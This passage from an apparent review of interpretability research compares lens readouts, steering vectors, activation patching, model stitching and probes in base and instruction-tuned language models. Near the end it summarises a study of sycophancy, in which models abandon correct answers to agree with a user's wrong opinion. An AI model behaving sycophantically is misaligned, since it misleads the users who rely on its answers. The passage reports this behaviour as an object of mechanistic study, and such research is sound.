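In the most striking case, a vector added at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy on capitals, although the lens on the unsteered model had the answer among its top ten tokens for at most 6% of questions. Even with the vector added, the lens reached only 8%. Nadaf takes this as evidence that the vectors work in a way the lens can't detect. A simpler explanation is that a reply counted as right if it contained the answer anywhere, while the lens score covered only the next token. The lens reproduces the model's output at the last layer, so the steered model probably gave many of its answers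 a token or more later, or in a spelling the lens score didn't count. Only steering worked for just 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, while both methods worked for 58.

### A head can pass every other test and still fail to transfer

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The heads had passed the tests researchers usually rely on. Removing them damaged one kind of task more than others, a linear readout could identify the task from their outputs, and restoring the original outputs repaired the damage. Quirke then tested whether a head's output could carry an operation, such as addition, into a prompt for a different one.

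Controls showed that patching between prompts for adding and subtracting clock times in Qwen2.5-7B moved something broader than the operation. Removing five heads lowered the right answer's log-probability by 1.88 on these tasks, compared with at most 0.49 on other kinds of task. For the leading head, restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired 6%. Moving this head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.21, but a control donor with the same operation as the recipient raised it by 1.34. The log-probabilities of other candidate answers in the same format also rose.

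In Quirke's main comparison, none of the eight heads or sets of heads that repaired damage at the prompt's tokens transferred an operation. Some had almost no effect, some moved the answer the wrong way, and others did no better than their controls. This repair therefore supports the claim that a head's work matters before the answer begins, but not the claim that its layer has already selected the operation.

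The failures don't show that the models lack a portable state. Quirke ran the full test in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The leading head in the clock example is also in the first layer, where it can read little more than the words themselves. Hundreds of other heads could still read the recipient's request to subtract.

Quirke's positive control shows how much the recipient prompt's instruction matters. In Qwen, adding a known function vector raised success from 27% to 80% on prompts that left the task open. The same vector never succeeded when the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do the opposite. An experimenter who suspects that layer 20 holds the instruction "name the capital" should therefore patch it first into an open prompt such as "Japan:", then into one with an instruction to name Japan's currency. If only the first patch produces "Tokyo", the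 layer 20 state can supply an instruction but can't override one elsewhere in the prompt.

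## Which differences in readout depth remain when the prompt is held fixed?

Two models given the same prompt can bring the answer to the final position at different depths. The cleanest comparison is between a base model, trained only to continue text, and a version of it further trained to follow instructions. The two share an architecture, and the instruction training starts from the base model's weights, so layer 20 in one corresponds to layer 20 in the other. But experimenters usually give the instruction-tuned version its chat template and the base model plain text, so the prompt differs along with the training.

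Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, measured how much this matters. Zhou decoded a next-token distribution $p_\ell$ at each layer and computed its distance from the model's own final distribution $p_L$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\ell \,\|\, p_L) = \sum_{v} p_\ell(v) \log \frac{p_\ell(v)}{p_L(v)}.$$

The distance is zero when a layer's prediction matches the model's final prediction. In six pairs of models, the instruction-tuned versions stayed further from their final predictions until later layers. To separate the effect of training from that of the template, Zhou then ran both versions on the same replies, token by token. The instruction-tuned version's late-layer distance exceeded the base model's by 1.18 nats with its template and by 0.55 nats when both versions read plain text. The template therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the difference.

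The 0.55 nats can't be converted into a number of layers. The distance can also grow just because the final prediction is more confident. Zhou matched tokens on final confidence and still found a gap, but with each version in its usual prompt format. The shared replies came from the instruction-tuned version, so the base model was processing text it would not have generated. With replies from the base model, the difference kept its sign, but the effect of the template was less clear.

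### Two judgments under one prompt

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models (4 to 12 billion parameters) with their post-trained versions on identical plain prompts. In one task, the models judged whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. In another, they judged whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. The prompts ended in "Answer:" or its German equivalent.

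Laubrock scored each reply by the log-probability of one answer word minus that of the other, averaged over both orders of the options. The measure of how well this score separates the two classes is

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC}),$$

where $z$ converts a probability into standard deviations. A $d'$ of 0 is chance, 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and a negative value means that the model ranks the classes the wrong way round. The table gives the results for two 32-layer models before and after supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example replies.

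| Task | Probes | OLMo 2 7B, answers | Apertus 1.5 8B, answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship of textbook summaries | 2.36 to 3.73, all models | −0.12 → −0.50 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| Truth of negated statements | 4.54 before and after | 0.80 → 3.36 | −0.88 → 4.54 |

The probes did far better than the answers on authorship, where 3.73 is the highest score possible with that number of texts. But a classifier using only word frequencies did at least as well, so the probes may have picked up little more than vocabulary. The change in the answers is also small. The drop in Apertus corresponds to a fall in AUC from about 0.62 to 0.49, and the models often gave nearly every text the same answer.

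The negated statements are a stronger case. Before fine-tuning, Apertus ranked most pairs backwards, even though the probes were already at their maximum of 4.54. Fine-tuning led it to rank essentially all of them correctly. A probe trained on statements without "not" ranked the negated statements backwards in both base models, as if "not" were missing, and in the right direction after fine-tuning. This suggests that the base models went wrong by failing to account for "not".

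### Combining the layers of two checkpoints

To find which layers carry the change, Laubrock used model stitching, which builds a hybrid from two versions of a model. The first $\ell$ layers come from version $A$ and the rest from version $B$:

$$h_\ell = f^{A}_{\ell} \circ \dots \circ f^{A}_{1}(x), \qquad \text{output} = g^{B} \circ f^{B}_{L} \circ \dots \circ f^{B}_{\ell+1}(h_\ell).$$

Here $x$ is the embedded prompt, each $f$ is a layer and $g$ is the final normalisation and output layer. This works without translating between the halves because both versions started from the same weights.

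For the negated statements, layers 9 to 16 mattered most. A hybrid with the first 8 layers from the OLMo 2 base model and the rest from the fine-tuned model scored 3.76, above the fine-tuned model's 3.20 on the same 300 pairs. A hybrid with the first 16 layers from the base model scored 0.38. In Apertus, replacing the first 8 layers with base layers left the improvement intact, replacing 12 removed most of it, and replacing 16 removed all of it.

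For authorship, the important layers were earlier. Using base weights in only the bottom eight layers of Apertus was enough to restore the base model's performance, and using fine-tuned weights in only those layers was enough to destroy it. In each case, the 24 layers above came from the other version. The weights that fine-tuning changed to produce an answer can be much lower in the stack than the layers where the answer becomes readable.

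Stitching itself also affects performance. When only the first layer of Apertus came from the fine-tuned version, the hybrid scored 0.73 on authorship, better than either original version. As a control, Laubrock tested hybrids of the same models on factual statements that both versions judged about equally well, and the hybrids performed much like the originals. But those judgments were far from chance, so they were probably harder to disturb. The hybrids show which weights are enough to transfer a difference to the other version, but not where the model computes it.

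A hybrid can also show whether a change in the upper layers works without the changes below it. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) tested all four combinations of lower and upper layers at the first token where two versions of a model disagreed. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, switching to the instruction-tuned upper layers raised the lead of the instruction-tuned model's token by 0.76 logits when the lower layers came from the base model, and by 2.44 logits when they came from the instruction-tuned model. The difference of 1.68 logits, called the interaction, means that much of the upper layers' effect depends on changes in the lower layers. A model fine-tuned on mathematics had almost no interaction on mathematical prompts, with effects of 3.43 and 3.28 logits.

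### Which positions carry the change?

Laubrock next ran both versions on the same prompt and swapped their residual streams at one layer, at some positions only. This is activation patching in which the donor and recipient have different weights instead of different prompts. The table shows how much of the improvement on negated statements the base model gained from the post-trained model's states.

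| Model | Layers | Largest share from the statement | Nearly all from the positions after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 82% at layer 12 | From layer 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 45% at layer 12 | From layer 20 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 32 | 23% at layers 12 and 14 | From layer 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 19% at layer 11 | From layer 20 |

In OLMo 2, the change appears first at the statement. Replacing only the statement's states at layer 12 gave the base model most of the improvement, even though it still used its own weights in every later layer. The statement's share of the improvement fell to 33% at layer 16 and to zero from layer 20, while the later positions' share rose to 97% at layer 16. The final position accounted for most of the improvement only from layer 20.

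In Apertus, the positions after the statement already carried 46% of the improvement at layer 6 and 96% at layer 10. They carried nearly all of it six layers earlier than in OLMo 2. The prompt wording was the same and both models have 32 layers, so a change of ending cannot explain this difference in depth. However, the two base models started from very different scores, and the fine-tuned Apertus was at the maximum, which compresses the shares.

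The Gemma results are less certain because the two base models put only 19% and 26% of their probability on the two answer words. In Gemma 3 4B, patching in both directions helped show that the post-trained statement states were needed for the improvement but not sufficient. Inserting them into the base model added little, but replacing them with the base model's states at layer 11 reduced the post-trained model's $d'$ from 3.42 to 0.09. In Gemma 3 12B, the instruction and question before the statement carried 90% of the improvement at layer 16, and the positions after the statement only 9%.

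For authorship, Laubrock repeated the exchange across layers in OLMo 2 and Apertus. In OLMo 2, the text's states did not transfer the difference at any layer. In Apertus, they transferred 22 to 46% of it to the base model at layers 2 to 12, and none from layer 14 onward. From that layer on, the difference was at the positions after the text in both models. This agrees with Loos and Eberle (2026), who exchanged stored attention states between models in *KV-Cache Patching* and found fine-tuned behaviour concentrated at system-prompt and chat-template tokens.

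Patching the text in the last few layers would have little effect in any model, but 18 layers of attention remain after layer 14, so the lack of an effect there is informative. It still doesn't show that the text's states are irrelevant, because later positions have already received information from the recipient's own version of the text in earlier layers. Exchanging the text's states at all layers up to a given depth would test whether they matter, but Laubrock did not do so.

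### Why the order of text and question matters

Under causal attention, a model's internal states at a text's positions don't depend on a question that comes after the text. If two versions of a model differ in those states, they encode the text differently in general. If the question comes first, the model can already evaluate the text for that question as it processes it, so a difference in those states could come from either the general encoding or the evaluation.

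The main prompt for negated statements put the question first, so the statement's large contribution in OLMo 2 could have meant that fine-tuning taught the model to check statements against a question it had already read. Laubrock tested this by moving the statement to the front. The statement's states still transferred 36%, 75% and 61% of the improvement at layers 10, 12 and 14, compared with 22%, 82% and 67% when the question came first. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement even before it reads the question.

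When the statement came first, its states in Apertus did not improve the base model at any layer, and they made it worse at layers 8 to 12. The positions after the statement now carried the full improvement from layer 12. The corresponding layer in OLMo 2 was again 16, so the gap between the two models shrank from six layers to four. Laubrock measured every second layer, so this change is only one measurement step, but it shows that a difference between models given the same prompt can depend on which prompt is used.

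The authorship task instead put the question after the text, but an instruction before the text had already named the two possible answers, which indicated what kind of judgment would follow. The effect of the text's states in the lower layers of Apertus may therefore reflect either a general change in encoding or a judgment that had already begun.

When the authorship question was moved to the front of the prompt, Laubrock patched only layer 16. Exchanging the text's states transferred at most 22% of the difference. Exchanging the states of the answer cue after the text transferred all of it in one of four cases and 42 to 49% in the others. Exchanging the question's states transferred 18 to 53% in three cases and had an effect in the wrong direction in the fourth. The text's states therefore carried little of the difference by the middle of the stack under either order, but with the question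 first, the difference was spread over several parts of the prompt.

The order also affected how post-training changed the answers. With the original prompt, post-training changed $d'$ for authorship by 0.43 on average, ignoring direction. Putting the question first shifted this effect by 0.30 on average, and in two of the six model families the average effect went from a decrease to an increase. Matching the prompts removes the confound between prompt and training, but the effect of training still depends on which prompt is used.

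### Ten layers between the probe and the patch

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, report a larger shift in depth. They asked models who is meant to leave in sentences such as "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". The answer is Mary in the first and John in the second, so choosing the nearest name fails on sentences with "promised". They used 48 items in English, Chinese and German.

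Lu and colleagues trained probes on the states at the two names and the final verb. They then replaced those states with states from another sentence of the same type and measured how often this corrected a wrong answer. To isolate the useful content of the patch, they subtracted the rate for donor sentences that the model had itself got wrong. The table compares the peaks for sentences of the "promised" type:

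| Model | Probe peak | Patching peak |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | Layer 7 | Layer 9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | Layer 18 | Layers 18 to 20 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction-tuned | Layer 16 | Layer 26 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | Layer 17 | Layer 27 |

They conclude that instruction tuning moves the usable form of the information about ten layers later. But they studied only four models, and only the two small Qwen models are a matched pair. In that pair, the patching peak moved six to eight layers later and the probe peak moved two layers earlier, so the ten-layer delay combines both shifts.

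The probe peaks are also less certain than the table suggests. For the "promised" type alone, the best probe on the small instruction-tuned model was at layer 19, which reduces the delay to seven layers. In the 14B model, a probe on the second name and the verb peaked at layer 22, which reduces the delay to five. When Lu and colleagues held out each main verb in turn, the probes on the small models lost much of their accuracy on the "promised" type, so those probes had partly learned to recognise verbs like "promised". The patching sweep started at each model's probe peak, so it could not have found a patching peak at an earlier layer.

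The late peak needs to be replicated with more items. In the small instruction-tuned model, which has 28 layers, the corrected patching effect was −0.05 at layer 20 and +0.37 at layer 26. Such a strong effect from words inside the sentence is surprising so close to the last layer. The results are compatible with a real delay after instruction tuning, but they don't establish its size.

### A critical layer that stays put

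Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) report the most stable layer in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, which studies models that give up a right answer to agree with the user. To find where the answer reaches the final position, they used multiple-choice questions without a user opinion. The donor prompt was the original question, and the recipient prompt swapped the letters of the right option and a wrong one while leaving their texts in place. Both prompts ended in "I believe the answer is (".

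The critical layer is defined as the last layer at which patching the final position gives a median recovery score below 0.1, so the answer becomes readable one layer later.

| Model | Critical layer | Lens probability of the right letter at that layer | First layer where it exceeds 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16 | 0.23 | 17 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 17 | 0.31 | 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 27 | 0.21 | 28 |

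Any threshold between 0.050 and 0.131 gives the same three layers. That range is narrow, but the median score rises above 0.66 within two layers, so even a much higher threshold would change the result little. A rule based on individual prompts is consistent with this result. The last layer at which no prompt reaches a recovery score of 0.5 is 16, 17 and 27 in the three models.

The lens check uses no patching, and its probabilities are normalized over the four letters, so chance is 0.25. The methods agree much more closely than in many of the earlier comparisons, probably because the prompt ends where a letter has to come next and the patch changes only which letter is right. For the same reason, the critical layer is where the letter arrives, and the model may have chosen the option in an earlier layer.

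Patching took effect at an earlier layer with a different recipient prompt. When the recipient contained a wrong opinion from the user, patching the final position in Llama began to restore the right answer at around layer 12, although the lens still showed no answer until after layer 16. Chen and colleagues conclude that the opinion reaches the final position before the model retrieves an answer. Both tests used the same model and ending, so the earlier onset comes from what the patch had to undo.

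They also compared the instruction-tuned Llama with its base model. Nine of the ten attention heads that contributed most to retrieving the answer were the same in both, with almost identical average effects of 0.118 and 0.117. The ten heads that most strongly carried the user's opinion had more than twice the effect in the instruction-tuned model that they had in the base model. Both models retrieved the letter in the same layers, whereas Lu and colleagues report a long delay after instruction tuning. Both results can hold because retrieving a letter after an opening bracket and working out who leaves in a sentence are different tasks. The instruction-tuned Llama also kept its chat template while the base model read plain text, so the prompts matched in wording but not in format.

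### Which prompts did these studies leave out?

Laubrock tested how a paraphrase of the authorship prompt affected the answers, but not how it affected the layers. The authorship prompts were all in German, the layer-by-layer exchange used only the textbook summaries, and the version with the question first covered a single layer. For the negated statements, the exchange across layers used 100 pairs, and only OLMo 2 and Apertus received both orders. All the prompts ended in a cue for the answer, so none of these results shows where the change would appear after a bare question mark.

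Lu and colleagues averaged over both orders of the two candidate answers when they checked accuracy, but they don't report a patching peak for each order. Their ten-layer figure comes from a question-and-answer format. Chen and colleagues tested the heads that carry the opinion on much more varied prompts, with free-form questions, opinions that only described an answer, and two-turn conversations, but their critical layer comes from one multiple-choice format with one ending.

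The missing experiment would test both the base and instruction-tuned models with each prompt ending. Zhou compared the instruction-tuned models with and without the template but tested the base models only without it, so we don't know whether the effect of instruction tuning depends on how the prompt ends. Instruction tuning could, for example, delay the readout of "Rome" much more after a bare question mark than after "Answer:".
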